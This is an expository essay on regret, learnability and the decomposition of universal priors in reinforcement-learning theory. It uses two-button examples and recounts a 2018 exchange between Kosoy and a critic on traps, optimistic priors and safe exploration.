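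The discount factor doesn't appear in the table, so a more patient agent gets the same regret. If Z has weight q and X and Y share the rest equally, the lowest Bayesian regret is (1 − q)/2. Changing q can therefore set this regret anywhere between 0 and 1/2 without changing the agent or its beliefs about its future. The prior is learnable only if q = 1. Even with q = 0.998, Bayesian regret can't fall below 0.001.

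The agent can't learn from experience which decomposition is right. Suppose it presses A and receives reward 1. If its hypotheses were X and Y, it is now certain of X. If it started with X, Y and Z, Bayes' rule gives posterior weights of (1/4 × 1)/(1/2) = 1/2 to X and (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2 to Z. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 1 at every later step, so these weights never change. The agent never learns whether A was bound to work or the coin happened to favor it, but the answer doesn't affect its future rewards.

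Regret bounds for practical algorithms also depend on the decomposition. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy bounds the average regret, over N equally likely hypotheses, of an agent that can delegate actions to an advisor. One version of the bound is proportional to the fourth root of N⁶ · ln N · (1 − γ), with further factors that depend on the environments and the advisor. Going from two hypotheses to four multiplies N⁶ · ln N by 128, so if the other factors stay the same, 1 − γ has to be 128 times smaller to give the same bound.

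The theorem's assumptions about the advisor also depend on the hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, the advisor must never enter a trap and must take a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability. An advisor that chooses a button by tossing a coin meets both conditions in Z. If the hypotheses are X and Y, the advisor must press A in X and B in Y, so it must already know which button is good.

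### From a single hypothesis to only deterministic ones

Any prior becomes learnable if one treats its whole mixture as a single hypothesis. The average optimal value across hypotheses is then Vmax(ξ), which the Bayes-optimal policy attains by definition, so that policy has zero Bayesian regret at every γ.

This includes the dogmatic prior. If the dogmatic mixture is the only hypothesis, the agent that keeps pressing A to avoid hell has no Bayesian regret. It still loses 0.7 in the real environment, but that environment is no longer one of its hypotheses. Low Bayesian regret limits regret only in environments with positive weight in the decomposition, and here only the mixture has positive weight.

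The opposite extreme is to allow only deterministic hypotheses, so that all uncertainty counts as ignorance. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss at every step and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Every policy has value 1/2. If the fair coin is the only hypothesis, regret is 0. If the hypotheses are all the infinite sequences of heads and tails, with a uniform prior, the best value in each hypothesis is 1, because some policy guesses that entire sequence correctly. Bayesian regret is then 1/2, however patient the agent is.

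This game has no traps, because a wrong guess loses only one step's reward. The regret is permanent because, under this decomposition, the agent is measured against someone who knows every toss in advance.

The deterministic hypotheses in this example can't form a countable class, because a countable mixture of infinite sequences gives at least one of them positive probability, while a fair coin gives every infinite sequence probability zero. So the prior must spread over uncountably many sequences, almost all of them uncomputable, and the sum in the regret formula becomes an integral. By Ryabko and Hutter's theorem, predicting only the computable sequences is learnable, but no mixture of them is a fair coin.

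*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* claims that every stochastic environment is equivalent to some mixture of deterministic ones. In its example, someone believes with probability 0.6 that a cat is behind the first door, although in each possibility they consider, the cat is definitely behind one particular door. The 0.6 comes from averaging over these possibilities.

Solomonoff's random programs and Levin's weighted sum can give different regret even when they produce the same mixture. An infinite string of random bits fed to a machine determines the machine's response to every possible sequence of actions, so each string is a deterministic environment. Levin's sum groups the strings by the machine that their first few bits describe, and treats the remaining bits as chance. Suppose the coin-guessing game has a 10-bit code. If the agent guesses optimally, the game adds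 no Bayesian regret as a single stochastic environment. Splitting it into one environment for each string of later bits adds 2^−10 × 1/2, or about 0.0005. Every other game of chance in the mixture also adds regret when split this way.

Hutter remarks in a footnote that readers who don't believe in objective probabilities can assume that the true environment is deterministic. This doesn't change what an agent should do under a given mixture. But replacing the fair coin with the sequence of tosses it will actually produce raises the best possible value from 1/2 to 1. A policy that was optimal for the fair coin now has regret 1/2, and learning could not have reduced it.

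Between these extremes, a finer decomposition can be harmless for a patient agent. One example is Laplace's rule, which can be decomposed as either a single urn or a coin of unknown bias. Suppose an agent guesses each symbol and earns 1 for every correct guess. Its best strategy is to guess whichever symbol it has seen more often. Its probability of being right is 1/2 on the first guess, 2/3 on the second and third, and 0.7 on the fourth, and approaches 3/4 as the guesses continue.

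| Hypotheses | Average of best values | Bayesian regret, γ = 0.99 | Bayesian regret, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One urn | Same as in the mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Coins of every bias | 0.75 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |
| Individual sequences | 1 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Someone who knows the coin's bias always guesses the likelier side. If every bias is equally likely, they are right 3/4 of the time on average. The uninformed agent eventually reaches the same rate, so being told the bias helps less and less as γ approaches 1, because the agent loses little reward while learning it. Knowing the individual sequence raises the success rate by another 1/4, whatever the value of γ.

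More generally, if we split the hypotheses in a learnable decomposition of any mixture, the prior stays learnable exactly when the average loss from the splits goes to zero as γ → 1. Splitting the urn into coins meets this condition, but splitting Z into X and Y does not.

### Properties of mixtures and properties of decompositions

The mixture alone determines the agent's forecasts, the value it expects from each policy, and which policies are Bayes-optimal. Dominance also depends only on the mixture. Z assigns every sequence of percepts at least half the probability that either X or Y assigns it, so Z dominates the class {X, Y, Z} whichever row of the first table we use to describe it.

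Full support, posterior weights, traps, regret and learnability all require a decomposition of the mixture. In the first table, only the prior over all three hypotheses has full support for {X, Y, Z}, and the only learnable prior is the one that puts all its weight on Z.

A request for a prior that is both universal and learnable therefore combines conditions on two different objects, and whether it can be met depends on what "universal" means. If it means dominance, the request is trivial to satisfy, because any universal mixture can be made the only hypothesis. If it means full support over a class that contains X and Y, no prior satisfies the request, because a prior with full support is learnable only if its class is, and this class is not. Neither version distinguishes sensible priors from foolish ones, since the dominance version allows every universal mixture, including the dogmatic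 one, and the full-support version rules them all out.

The mixture does place some limits on the decomposition. Some dominating semimeasures lose too little probability to come from a prior with full support. Wood and colleagues give the minimum: after a string of length n, the share of probability lost must be at least c · 2^−K(n), where c is a positive constant. But a mixture that meets this minimum may still come from a prior without full support. For instance, it can always be decomposed into a single hypothesis.

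Similarly, different machines can produce the same distribution. According to *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability (2015)*, for every universal machine that runs on random bits, there is a non-universal machine that produces exactly the same distribution over outputs, so you can't tell from the distribution alone whether a universal machine generated it.

### A class that contains its own averages

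In some classes, every mixture has only one decomposition. The class {X, Y} is an example, because the weight of X must equal the probability that pressing A is rewarded. Adding Z to the class allows other decompositions, since Z can replace equal amounts of X and Y.

The standard universal class contains X, Y and Z, along with averages of many other environments. *Universal Learning Theory (2011)* treats measures, environments and models as the same objects, with one hypothesis for each measure. This is convenient for prediction, but it makes Z a separate hypothesis from the two environments it averages.

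The class even contains its own universal mixture, provided an algorithm can approximate the weights from below. This was an attraction for prediction, but it also allows us to change the regret of a universal prior almost at will. Let w be a universal prior with mixture ξ, and choose a rational number q between 0 and 1. Multiply all the weights by q, then add 1 − q to the weight of ξ itself. The new mixture is

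q · ξ + (1 − q) · ξ = ξ

The new prior still has full support because every weight is still positive. Leike and Hutter build the dogmatic prior the same way, but they mix in an environment other than ξ. Mixing in ξ itself changes only the decomposition.

The Bayes-optimal agent's regret in the hypothesis ξ is 0, so the weight there adds nothing to the total. If its Bayesian regret was R, it is now

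q · Σ w(ν) · Vmax(ν) + (1 − q) · Vmax(ξ) − Vmax(ξ) = q · R

With q = 1/1,000, Bayesian regret is at most 0.001, but the agent's forecasts and actions are the same as before, and so is its reward in every environment. A small Bayesian regret is therefore not evidence of a universal agent's quality unless someone has first justified the decomposition. It is harder to make the prior learnable this way, because R doesn't go to zero, so q · R doesn't either for any fixed positive q. Only q = 0 would make the prior learnable, and that would remove full support.

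No history h changes the weight we added to the extra hypothesis, because its posterior value is (1 − q) · ξ(h)/ξ(h) = 1 − q. Only the rest of the prior concentrates on environments that fit the evidence.

Some changes of decomposition do not affect learnability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* rewrites a mixture of semimeasures as a mixture of normalised ones. For example, a semimeasure with a total initial probability of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 becomes one with a total of 1 and a weight of 0.08. When environments are rescaled in the same way, the best value in each rises by the same factor as its weight falls, so Bayesian regret stays the same. Regret changes when a hypothesis is split into parts with different optimal policies, or when such parts are merged.

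### Do the weights 2^−K settle the matter?

One could object that AIXI's definition fixes the decomposition by giving every environment ν the weight 2^−K(ν). A designer who follows the definition can't move weight from X and Y to Z just to reduce regret.

These weights fix a decomposition, but a different machine can fix another decomposition of the same mixture. For the part of the prior that concerns only the buttons, suppose that on one machine the shortest descriptions of X and Y take 10 bits and that of Z takes 12. After rescaling, the weights are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the lowest Bayesian regret is 4/9, or about 0.44. On another machine, X and Y still take 10 bits but Z takes 8. The weights are now 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the lowest regret is 1/6, or about 0.17. The mixture is Z in both cases, so changing the machine reduces the lowest regret by more than half without changing any forecast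 or action. The difference does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

The ambiguity remains even if we insist on weights that come from program lengths and keep the entire universal mixture fixed. Take a universal machine U and build a machine U′ that ignores the first bit of its program and runs the rest on U. With random input, U′ produces the same outputs as U with the same probabilities. Its programs can be grouped in at least two ways:

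- We can ignore the first bit, as the machine does, and group programs by the code that follows it. This gives the original weights.
- We can treat an initial 1 as a complete one-bit code for the universal mixture itself, with all the later bits as chance, and group only the programs that start with 0 by the code that follows. This multiplies the original weights by 1/2 and adds 1/2 to the weight of ξ.

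Both groupings derive their weights from code lengths, but Bayesian regret in the second is half that in the first. Choosing between them means deciding where the description of the world ends and its random input begins. The output distribution alone doesn't determine this choice. Wood and colleagues include it in their definition by defining a universal machine together with a list of machines and a code for each entry.

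Accepting the objection would fix the decomposition and so settle whether the universal prior is learnable, but the prior would still be unlearnable. Its weights 2^−K are all positive, so X and Y both keep some weight whatever the machine.

The weights can also be interpreted in more than one way. Hutter writes that w(ν) can be seen as the agent's prior degree of belief that ν is the true environment. For prediction, Wyeth and Hutter describe another interpretation, in which the mixture is an effective way to combine many forecasts and its components need not be true. The forecasts are the same under both interpretations, but regret means something different. If the weights are beliefs, regret compares the agent with someone who knows which hypothesis is true. If the components are only forecasting tools, there may be no true hypothesis, and regret compares the agent with the components'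 best values, which nobody chose as a benchmark for judging actions.

Under either interpretation, description length measures how simple an environment is to specify. X, where the good button is fixed, and Z, where it is random, can both have short descriptions. The difference in length affects their weights, but we can't infer from it whether an agent that pressed the wrong button lacked knowledge or was unlucky.

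## Ways to separate chance from ignorance

An agent that pressed the wrong button lacked knowledge if its world was X or Y, and was unlucky if its world was Z. The mixture is the same in both cases, so a decomposition needs some other justification. Statisticians, information theorists and philosophers have each suggested a way to distinguish chance in the world from the agent's ignorance. Another option is to stop using regret, the quantity that makes the distinction matter.

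### Splitting only what unlimited data could tell apart

In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable measure on infinite binary sequences is a mixture of coins with fixed biases, and that only one weighting of the biases produces it. A measure is exchangeable if the probability of a finite string depends on how many zeros and ones it contains but not on their order.

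The urn from the previous section is exchangeable. For example, it produces 110 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 and 011 with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. It is equivalent to exactly one mixture of coins, Laplace's, in which every bias is equally likely. As the draws continue, the share of ones approaches a limit that varies from run to run. This limit corresponds to the coin's bias, and an observer with unlimited data could determine it.

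But an infinite record also distinguishes each sequence from every other, so we need to narrow the rule to keep a fair coin as a single hypothesis. We can ask whether a fact would still show in the record after we deleted any finite stretch at the beginning. The coin's bias would, because the first million tosses don't affect the long-run frequency, but the result of the third toss would not. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, any property of a fair coin's tosses that survives every such deletion has probability 0 or 1, so no such property can split the fair coin into further hypotheses. Facts that survive deletion are also useful to a learner, who can discover them from early data and apply them to later data. This is why splitting the urn into coins added almost nothing to a patient guesser's regret, while splitting the coins into sequences added a permanent 1/4.

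The ergodic decomposition extends the idea to all stationary processes. A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability one, each finite pattern has a long-run frequency that is the same from run to run. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones in exactly one way. For example, the one-toss environment, which tosses a fair coin once and repeats the result forever, splits into a process that produces all zeros and one that produces all ones. A process that picks its first symbol at random and then alternates between 0 and 1 does not split, because both possible sequences have the same pattern frequencies. The deletion test would split it, provided the observer counts the deleted symbols. The disagreement matters little for prediction, because seeing one symbol is enough to know the rest.

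If an agent presses A on the two-button panel, its rewards are 1 forever or 0 forever, each with probability 1/2. This is the one-toss environment, and the ergodic decomposition splits it into a case where A always gives 1 and a case where A always gives 0. The same is true of B. However, the theorem applies to one policy's data at a time, and no agent can press both buttons first, so the data don't determine how to match the two cases for A with the two cases for B.

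If A pays exactly when B doesn't, the hypotheses are X and Y. But they could also be an environment where both buttons pay and an environment where neither does. With weight 1/2 each, these two also average to Z, since each button pays with probability 1/2. The agent's choice then makes no difference under either hypothesis, so its regret is 0. With X and Y, the lowest Bayesian regret is 1/2. We can also combine all four environments, giving weight p to each of X and Y and weight 1/2 − p to each of the other two. The mixture is still Z, and the average of the best values is

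2p + (1/2 − p) = 1/2 + p

The lowest Bayesian regret is therefore p, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

Repetition would help the agent separate chance from ignorance. Suppose it could press once on each of many panels. If a separate coin toss determined each panel's wiring, the probability that A would give a reward on twenty panels in a row would be about one in a million, so such a run would be strong evidence that the panels share their wiring. The agent could then try B on the next few. With a single panel and an irreversible press, it has no such evidence. A theorem that Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1980 has a similar limitation. It extends de Finetti's result from coins to Markov chains, provided the process returns to its starting state infinitely often, and a trap can prevent that return.

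One could split a hypothesis only on facts that an agent can discover in time to use, and treat everything else as chance. Z would then remain a single hypothesis. But an agent that jumped off a cliff without knowing whether the fall would be fatal would also have no regret, because it could not have tested the cliff safely. The rule makes priors learnable by excluding such losses from regret.

### Letting description length decide

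In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in a single string. A two-part code first describes a set S of strings that contains the string x, which takes K(S) bits. It then gives the position of x in a list of that set, which takes log₂|S| bits. The set is a sufficient statistic for x if the two parts together are about as short as the shortest description of x:

K(S) + log₂|S| ≈ K(x)

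The simplest set with this property is the minimal sufficient statistic. It captures the regularity in x, and x's position in the list is incompressible detail.

The table compares four ways to describe a typical string of 1,000 bits that contains exactly 250 ones. It leaves out the few bits of overhead that each description needs.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remaining detail | Total |
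|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All strings of 1,000 bits with 250 ones | 10 | 806 | 816 |
| This string alone | 816 | 0 | 816 |
| The urn | 0 | 816 | 816 |

The second and third sets are sufficient, and the second is far simpler, so the number of ones belongs in the model and their positions in the noise. This matches de Finetti's distinction between a coin's bias and its individual tosses.

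The agreement fails when the model is the urn. The urn is a probability distribution, so the second part of the code takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits, where P(x) is the probability the urn gives to the string. The total is again 816 bits, but the model no longer has to state the number of ones, so that information now counts as noise. A universal mixture used as a single model would treat every regularity as noise in the same way. Theorists usually exclude the mixture by requiring models to be computable, but this requirement does not exclude the urn, which is computable.

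On the panel, it takes one bit to say which button is good. Suppose everything else about the panel takes 9 bits to describe. X then takes 10 bits and predicts the reward from A exactly. Z takes 9 bits, plus one more to record how its coin fell, so both totals are 10. Z is the minimal sufficient statistic, but it is only one bit shorter than X, and description lengths are meaningful only up to a constant that depends on the universal machine. In the previous section's example, Z took two bits more than X on one machine and two bits fewer on the other.

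More data don't break the tie. After twenty panels with the same good button, X still needs one bit to name that button. A model that tosses a new coin for each panel needs 20 bits of noise, but a model that tosses one coin for the whole row needs only one, so it still ties with X.

A two-part code can therefore show that a fact persists without showing whether the agent was ignorant of it. A random 20-bit password is incompressible, so the code can treat it as noise that the environment generated once at the start, even though a patient agent could learn the password and use it forever. Separating chance from ignorance by description length also leaves an error of a few bits, which matters because a single bit can determine which button is a trap.

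### Treating the split as a fact about chance

Many philosophers believe that some probabilities exist in the world, whatever anyone thinks about them. On this view, a radium atom has a definite chance of decaying in the next hour, and a physicist can be wrong about it. Credence is a person's degree of belief. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule connecting chance and credence, the Principal Principle. If you know an event has chance x, and your other evidence bears on the outcome only through that chance, your credence should be x.

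Someone who is unsure of the chances should then average over the possibilities:

credence in an event = Σ (credence that ν gives the true chances) · ν(event)

This is the formula for a mixture in which each hypothesis is a possible assignment of chances, and its prior weight is the agent's credence that the assignment is correct. A decomposition of the mixture is right if its hypotheses are the assignments that the agent thinks might be correct.

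Lewis held that chances change over time and that past events have chance 0 or 1. Suppose a coin toss at noon decides which button is good, nobody sees the result, and the agent presses a button at one o'clock. At eleven o'clock, each button has a 1/2 chance of being good, so the only hypothesis is Z and regret is 0. At half past twelve, the chance that A will pay is either 0 or 1, so the hypotheses are X and Y and the lowest Bayesian regret is 1/2. The agent's credence that A will pay is 1/2 at both times, and so is the value it expects.

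A designer therefore has to choose when to evaluate the chances. The start of the agent's life seems natural, since that is when the agent receives its prior. Uncertainty about facts already settled by then would count as ignorance, and uncertainty about later coin tosses would count as chance.

Lewis also thought that a deterministic world has no chances other than 0 and 1. If our world is deterministic, every hypothesis has to be deterministic too, and an agent that guesses coin tosses has a regret of 1/2 forever, whereas its regret is 0 if the tosses are truly random. Physicists may be unable to tell which is correct, because Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, makes the same experimental predictions as the standard textbook theory, which is not deterministic. The agent's regret would then depend on a question that neither the agent nor its designer could answer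 by experiment.

De Finetti rejected objective chance, declaring in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* that probability does not exist. By his theorem, a person whose beliefs about a sequence are exchangeable will make the same forecasts as someone who believes in a coin with an unknown bias, so the coin is only a convenient way to describe those beliefs. On this view, the mixture fully describes the agent's opinion about the panel. One can still compare the agent with an informant who knows which button is good, but no fact about chance makes that the correct comparison.

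In later work, Lewis tied chances to the best summary of everything that happens in the world, where the best summary balances simplicity against informativeness and fit. This makes chance less mysterious, but it brings back the difficulty with description length, because one press on one panel makes almost no difference to a summary of the whole world. The laws in that summary may cover the coin inside the panel, but if they don't, the summary can leave open whether the coin's outcome is a matter of chance.

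### Judging an agent by its value in the mixture

Regret is undefined without a decomposition, but the agent's value in the mixture, V(π, ξ), is still defined. In the 2018 discussion, a critic of Kosoy's agenda proposed relying on something like this value. Kosoy had asked what assumption could exclude X or Y, since no learnable class contains both. The critic saw no reason to exclude either and instead suggested an agent resembling AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee of optimal behaviour across a broad class of environments. The critic thought asymptotic optimality could apply to bounded optimisation problems, but not to steering a civilisation.

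Under this standard, if each button on the panel is equally likely to be good, both presses have value 1/2. If A is good with probability 0.9, pressing A has value 0.9 and pressing B has value 0.1. The source of the uncertainty does not affect these values. For a fixed prior, the standard also ranks policies in the same order as Bayesian regret. Lattimore and Hutter proved that deterministic agents cannot achieve strong asymptotic optimality at a fixed discount.

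Kosoy considered a version of this proposal in which an algorithm only has to approach Bayes-optimality as γ → 1. She would have kept regret bounds only to guarantee that an AI system acquires human knowledge and values. But she thought this version was probably the wrong approach, partly because such algorithms seemed computationally feasible for some learnable classes but not in general.

Her example was posterior sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Without traps, an unlucky draw does little lasting harm. On the panel, if X has weight 0.9 and Y has 0.1, posterior sampling presses A with probability 0.9. Its value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Pressing A for certain gives 0.9, and a more patient agent still loses the 0.08 difference.

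The critic gave a more alarming example of the same problem, arguing that if an agent assigned 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, sampling would lead it to start a war with 5% probability in each round of learning. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis first. Its initial policy would favour the more likely view that war is harmful, so it would lose value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis were true.

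In 2018, Kosoy had no proof that Bayes-optimality is hard to approximate in general, and she asked for a proof or a refutation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* later asserted that the problem is NP-hard when traps are allowed. Hardness is a reason to doubt that an agent can reach the standard, but it doesn't make the standard wrong. On the panel, an agent can find the Bayes-optimal action with one comparison.

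Kosoy's other objection was that an average over possible worlds doesn't explain why intelligence works in this one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this point by noting that humans evolved while finding berries and escaping lions, yet can also write software and build rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with some guarantee for individual environments. She also defines learning a fact as coming to behave optimally given that fact, so without such guarantees she would lose her account of which facts an agent can learn and how quickly.

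The critic answered that evolution could have selected the prior. Suppose there is a simple algorithm like AIXI that can run with any prior, and a simple prior that works well in our world. Evolution tries many priors, so it may find that one. Blind search would need about a billion trials to find a particular prior with a 30-bit description, and about 10^30 trials for one with a 100-bit description. An animal with the right prior would do well in our world but would have no guarantee of doing well in others.

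Kosoy replied that an agent's success in our world must not be a coincidence, because otherwise the theory hasn't fully captured what intelligence is. She also pointed out that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very poorly in particular worlds. An agent that thinks raising its left arm might send it to hell never raises the arm, so it never finds out otherwise. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia".

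The dogmatic prior produces the same behaviour, and we can't detect the fault by the critic's standard. If we judge the dogmatic agent by its value in its own mixture, no policy scores higher. We can detect the fault by measuring regret when the real environment is among the hypotheses, but not when the dogmatic mixture is the only hypothesis.

The critic came to agree with part of Kosoy's objection. Evolution can explain why an animal has a good prior, but the critic granted that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe. Bayesian reasoning can't prove that there is one. If physics is simple enough, an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing it, but the critic saw no similar argument for agents with limited computing power. The critic also accepted that the right prior seems hard to specify directly, and thought learning theory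 might help people choose one. But the critic didn't expect learning theory alone to produce an algorithm that anyone would be happy to trust with big decisions.

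## Assumptions about the prior as a whole

One explanation of why a simple prior might work well in our world is that an agent usually knows enough to avoid each trap by the time it meets it. A child learns about falling from chairs and stairs long before it stands at the edge of a cliff. Kosoy found this idea alluring in the 2018 discussion. This assumption would admit far more environments than value-stability, which excludes every environment where an irreversible mistake is possible.

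No environment satisfies or violates this assumption on its own. Suppose the two-button panel carries a label that names one of the buttons. The label is correct in two environments, X with the label "A" and Y with the label "B". An agent that presses the named button has no regret in either, so the class containing just these two is learnable. Adding Y with the label "A" makes the class unlearnable, because this environment gives the same percepts as X with the label "A" until the first press, and the agent faces the original problem again. X itself has not changed, but its label is useful knowledge only if the prior gives no weight to an environment where the same label is false.

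A universal prior always gives some weight to environments with false labels, because a false label adds only a few bits to a program. If it adds six bits, the two false-label environments hold 1/65 of the weight on the panel. The best policy is still to trust the label. Its Bayesian regret is 1/65, or about 0.015, which may be tolerable but does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

An exact statement of the assumption would require that an agent using the prior can collect enough evidence before each trap, and that its expected losses vanish as γ → 1. This is close to the definition of a learnable prior, and Kosoy herself doubted that the assumption adds anything to learnability.

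### Learning in layers

She tried to give the idea more content by dividing the learning into stages. In her model, a chain of learners runs from evolution to humanity to an individual or small group, and perhaps later to artificial general intelligence. Each learner inherits what the previous one found out and searches harder.

The formal version uses a sequence of increasingly powerful learning algorithms L₀, L₁, L₂, …. L₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, few enough that ε₀ · T₀ is far below 1. L₁ then takes over, updates on everything L₀ observed, and falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁. Every later stage i must also keep εᵢ · Tᵢ far below 1, as must L₁. The algorithms could be different agents or successive phases of one agent's exploration. On the labelled panel, L₀ could read the label without touching the buttons, and L₁ could press one.

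If ε₀ is one in a million and T₀ is 10,000, the first stage has a risk of about 1%. A hundred stages with the same risk end in a trap with probability 63%, so the risks must shrink if the sequence is long. Halving them at each stage keeps the total below 2%.

As evidence that our world is like this, Kosoy pointed out that evolution had never, in billions of years, produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth. The only explanation she could think of was that so much destruction is hard to cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody is left to report from planets where life did destroy itself.

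The critic of Kosoy's agenda had other reasons to doubt the layered assumption. The critic argued that most species have gone extinct, and that foreseeable technology could drive humans extinct too. The critic also argued that we can't fully explore our present layer, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite. Earlier layers have already taught us that nuclear war is a bad idea, so a safe explorer would never need that test. The critic thought the assumption was interesting to research, but expected our world not to satisfy it and objected to treating algorithms that rely on it as safe to run.

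### When every learnable class passes

If we fix the sequence of algorithms in advance, including whatever priors they use, the layered conditions apply to one environment at a time. We can run L₀ in an environment and see how often it falls into traps. The conditions still depend on the whole prior, but now through the choice of algorithms.

Kosoy pointed out that the conditions then exclude little. For any learnable class, the algorithm L₀ that learns it loses almost nothing to traps in any member of the class, so the whole class satisfies them. The class {X} satisfies them if L₀ presses A, and {Y} does if L₀ presses B. The assumption permits either class and gives no reason to prefer one.

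She suggested limiting the computational complexity of L₀. Suppose the label shows the product of two very large primes, and A is the good button exactly when the middle digit of the smaller prime is odd. An agent with unlimited computing power can factor the number and press the right button, so the class of all such panels is learnable. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor such numbers quickly, so a fast baseline would have to guess. The limit therefore gives the assumption some content, but it doesn't help with the plain panel, where "press A" and "press B" are equally easy to compute.

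### The optimistic prior

Kosoy's next proposal was to change the weights. Start with an unbiased universal prior w₀, and shrink the weight of each hypothesis according to how badly the agent would do if it were true:

w(ν) = w₀(ν) · exp(−β · Regret(π_θ, ν)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The policy π_θ is a slightly randomised version of the Bayes-optimal policy, and θ sets the amount of randomness. With β = 2, before rescaling, a hypothesis in which the agent has regret 0.5 keeps 37% of its weight, and one in which the agent has no regret keeps all its weight.

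The policy π_θ is optimal (apart from the randomness) for the new weights w, so w appears on both sides of the formula. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a prior that the formula returns when given that prior's policy. Kosoy compared it to an equilibrium of a cooperative game in which one player picks the environment, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret.

She didn't solve the equation for an example, so the following solution for the two buttons is not hers. X and Y have equal weight in w₀, and d is the difference w(X) − w(Y) in the new prior. In the mixture, pressing A has value w(X) and pressing B has value w(Y). The randomised policy follows the softmax rule, which chooses each button with probability proportional to e^(value/θ). The probability of A minus the probability of B is therefore tanh(d/(2θ)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

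Regret in X is the probability of pressing B, and regret in Y is the probability of pressing A. The formula therefore gives

w(X) / w(Y) = exp(β · tanh(d/2θ))

Two weights that add up to 1 and have the ratio e^r differ by tanh(r/2), so

d = tanh( (β/2) · tanh(d/2θ) )

The even split, d = 0, always solves this. Near zero, the right-hand side has slope β/4θ, and it flattens out further away. If β ≤ 4θ, the even split is the only solution. If β is larger, two lopsided solutions appear, one favouring each button. These are the values for θ = 0.1, taking the solution that favours X wherever there is one:

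| β | Weights of X and Y | Probability of pressing A | Regret in Y | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.989 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

Bayesian regret falls because the prior gives up on Y. An agent that is actually in Y does worse and worse.

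Each lopsided row has a mirror image, with Y favoured, that also solves the equation, and nothing in the problem distinguishes the two. If we start near the even split and apply the formula repeatedly, a rounding error could decide which button the agent favours. With β = 1, weights of 0.505 and 0.495 reach 0.73 and 0.27 within six rounds. A large β can also override the original prior. If w₀ favours X by two to one and β = 3, one solution still gives Y a weight of 0.91. Kosoy considered accepting only Pareto-efficient equilibria, but this wouldn't determine which solution to use, because pressing A in X and pressing B in Y both have zero regret.

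Regret is never more than 1, so every hypothesis keeps at least a fraction e^−β of its original weight after the reweighting. The new mixture therefore still dominates everything the old one did, and a predictor that uses it loses at most β extra nats. But Bayesian regret is also at least e^−β times its old minimum, so a fixed β can't make an unlearnable prior learnable. That would require β to grow without limit as γ → 1, which drives the weight of Y to zero.

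### What the random slips do

Kosoy described β as optimism about the agent's ability to learn and θ as optimism about slack, meaning that the agent can learn despite some errors. θ matters more than its small role in the button calculation suggests.

In the earlier environments G and H, A always gives 1/2, while B gives 1 in G and ends all reward in H. Their weights in w₀ are 0.4 and 0.6, and β is 2. The first case is an agent that never acts at random. If it always presses A, its regret is 0.5 in G and 0 in H, so the formula lowers the weight of G to about 0.20. Pressing A is then even more clearly right, so the "optimistic" prior has made B look worse. There is also an opposite solution. If the agent presses B, it has no regret in G, and the weight of G rises to 0.64, which makes pressing B right.

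If the agent is very patient and presses the unintended button on 1% of steps, it will eventually press B even when it intends to press A. In G, it then discovers the better button and has a regret of about 0.005, whereas in H it loses nearly all the reward it could have had, a regret of 0.5. Only the solution that favours G remains, so the slips make the formula disfavour worlds in which a single slip is fatal. An agent that is actually in H therefore intends to press B on its first step.

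### Reasons for expecting a kind world

The critic called the optimistic prior a hack because an agent that uses it assumes its environment is favourable in general. The critic thought the agent should instead expect it to be favourable in the particular ways that its knowledge of the world supports, and compared the optimistic prior to assuming that things mysteriously end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

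In exchange, the critic offered some physical reasons why people can avoid many traps:

- The laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times, so lessons carry over.
- They are also local, and most effects of a local action dissipate after a while, for instance into heat. What remains of an earthquake years later is mostly a statistical fact about lost production and health.
- When a small change does have large and predictable effects, as in a computer, some agent has often built and maintained the system, and some agents can understand it.
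- Small things can serve as models of large ones. A city resembles a nation in many ways.

Some of the critic's reasons were social. Parents make their children's surroundings safer, and when an agent has many copies, the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail.

The argument is consistent even with chaos, as in the butterfly effect, where a tiny disturbance changes the weather. Nobody can predict how the weather will change, so an agent can treat the change as noise and needn't fear it as the consequence of a particular action.

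Kosoy found these principles reasonable. She read several of them as special cases of one condition, that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as a whole as long as nobody strays too far from some baseline policy, perhaps with a limit on computation as well. Macroscopic physics is not reversible, but a steady source of usable energy such as the sun can make up for that. She thought the condition might also allow permanent damage that stays local, if there is enough room elsewhere.

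This improves on the optimistic prior because it gives a reason for trusting some worlds over others, but it does not yet define a class. Kosoy considered requiring that what can be learned from the safely reachable part of the world determine everything else, but saw that a very broad range of priors would satisfy this, with no criterion for choosing among them.

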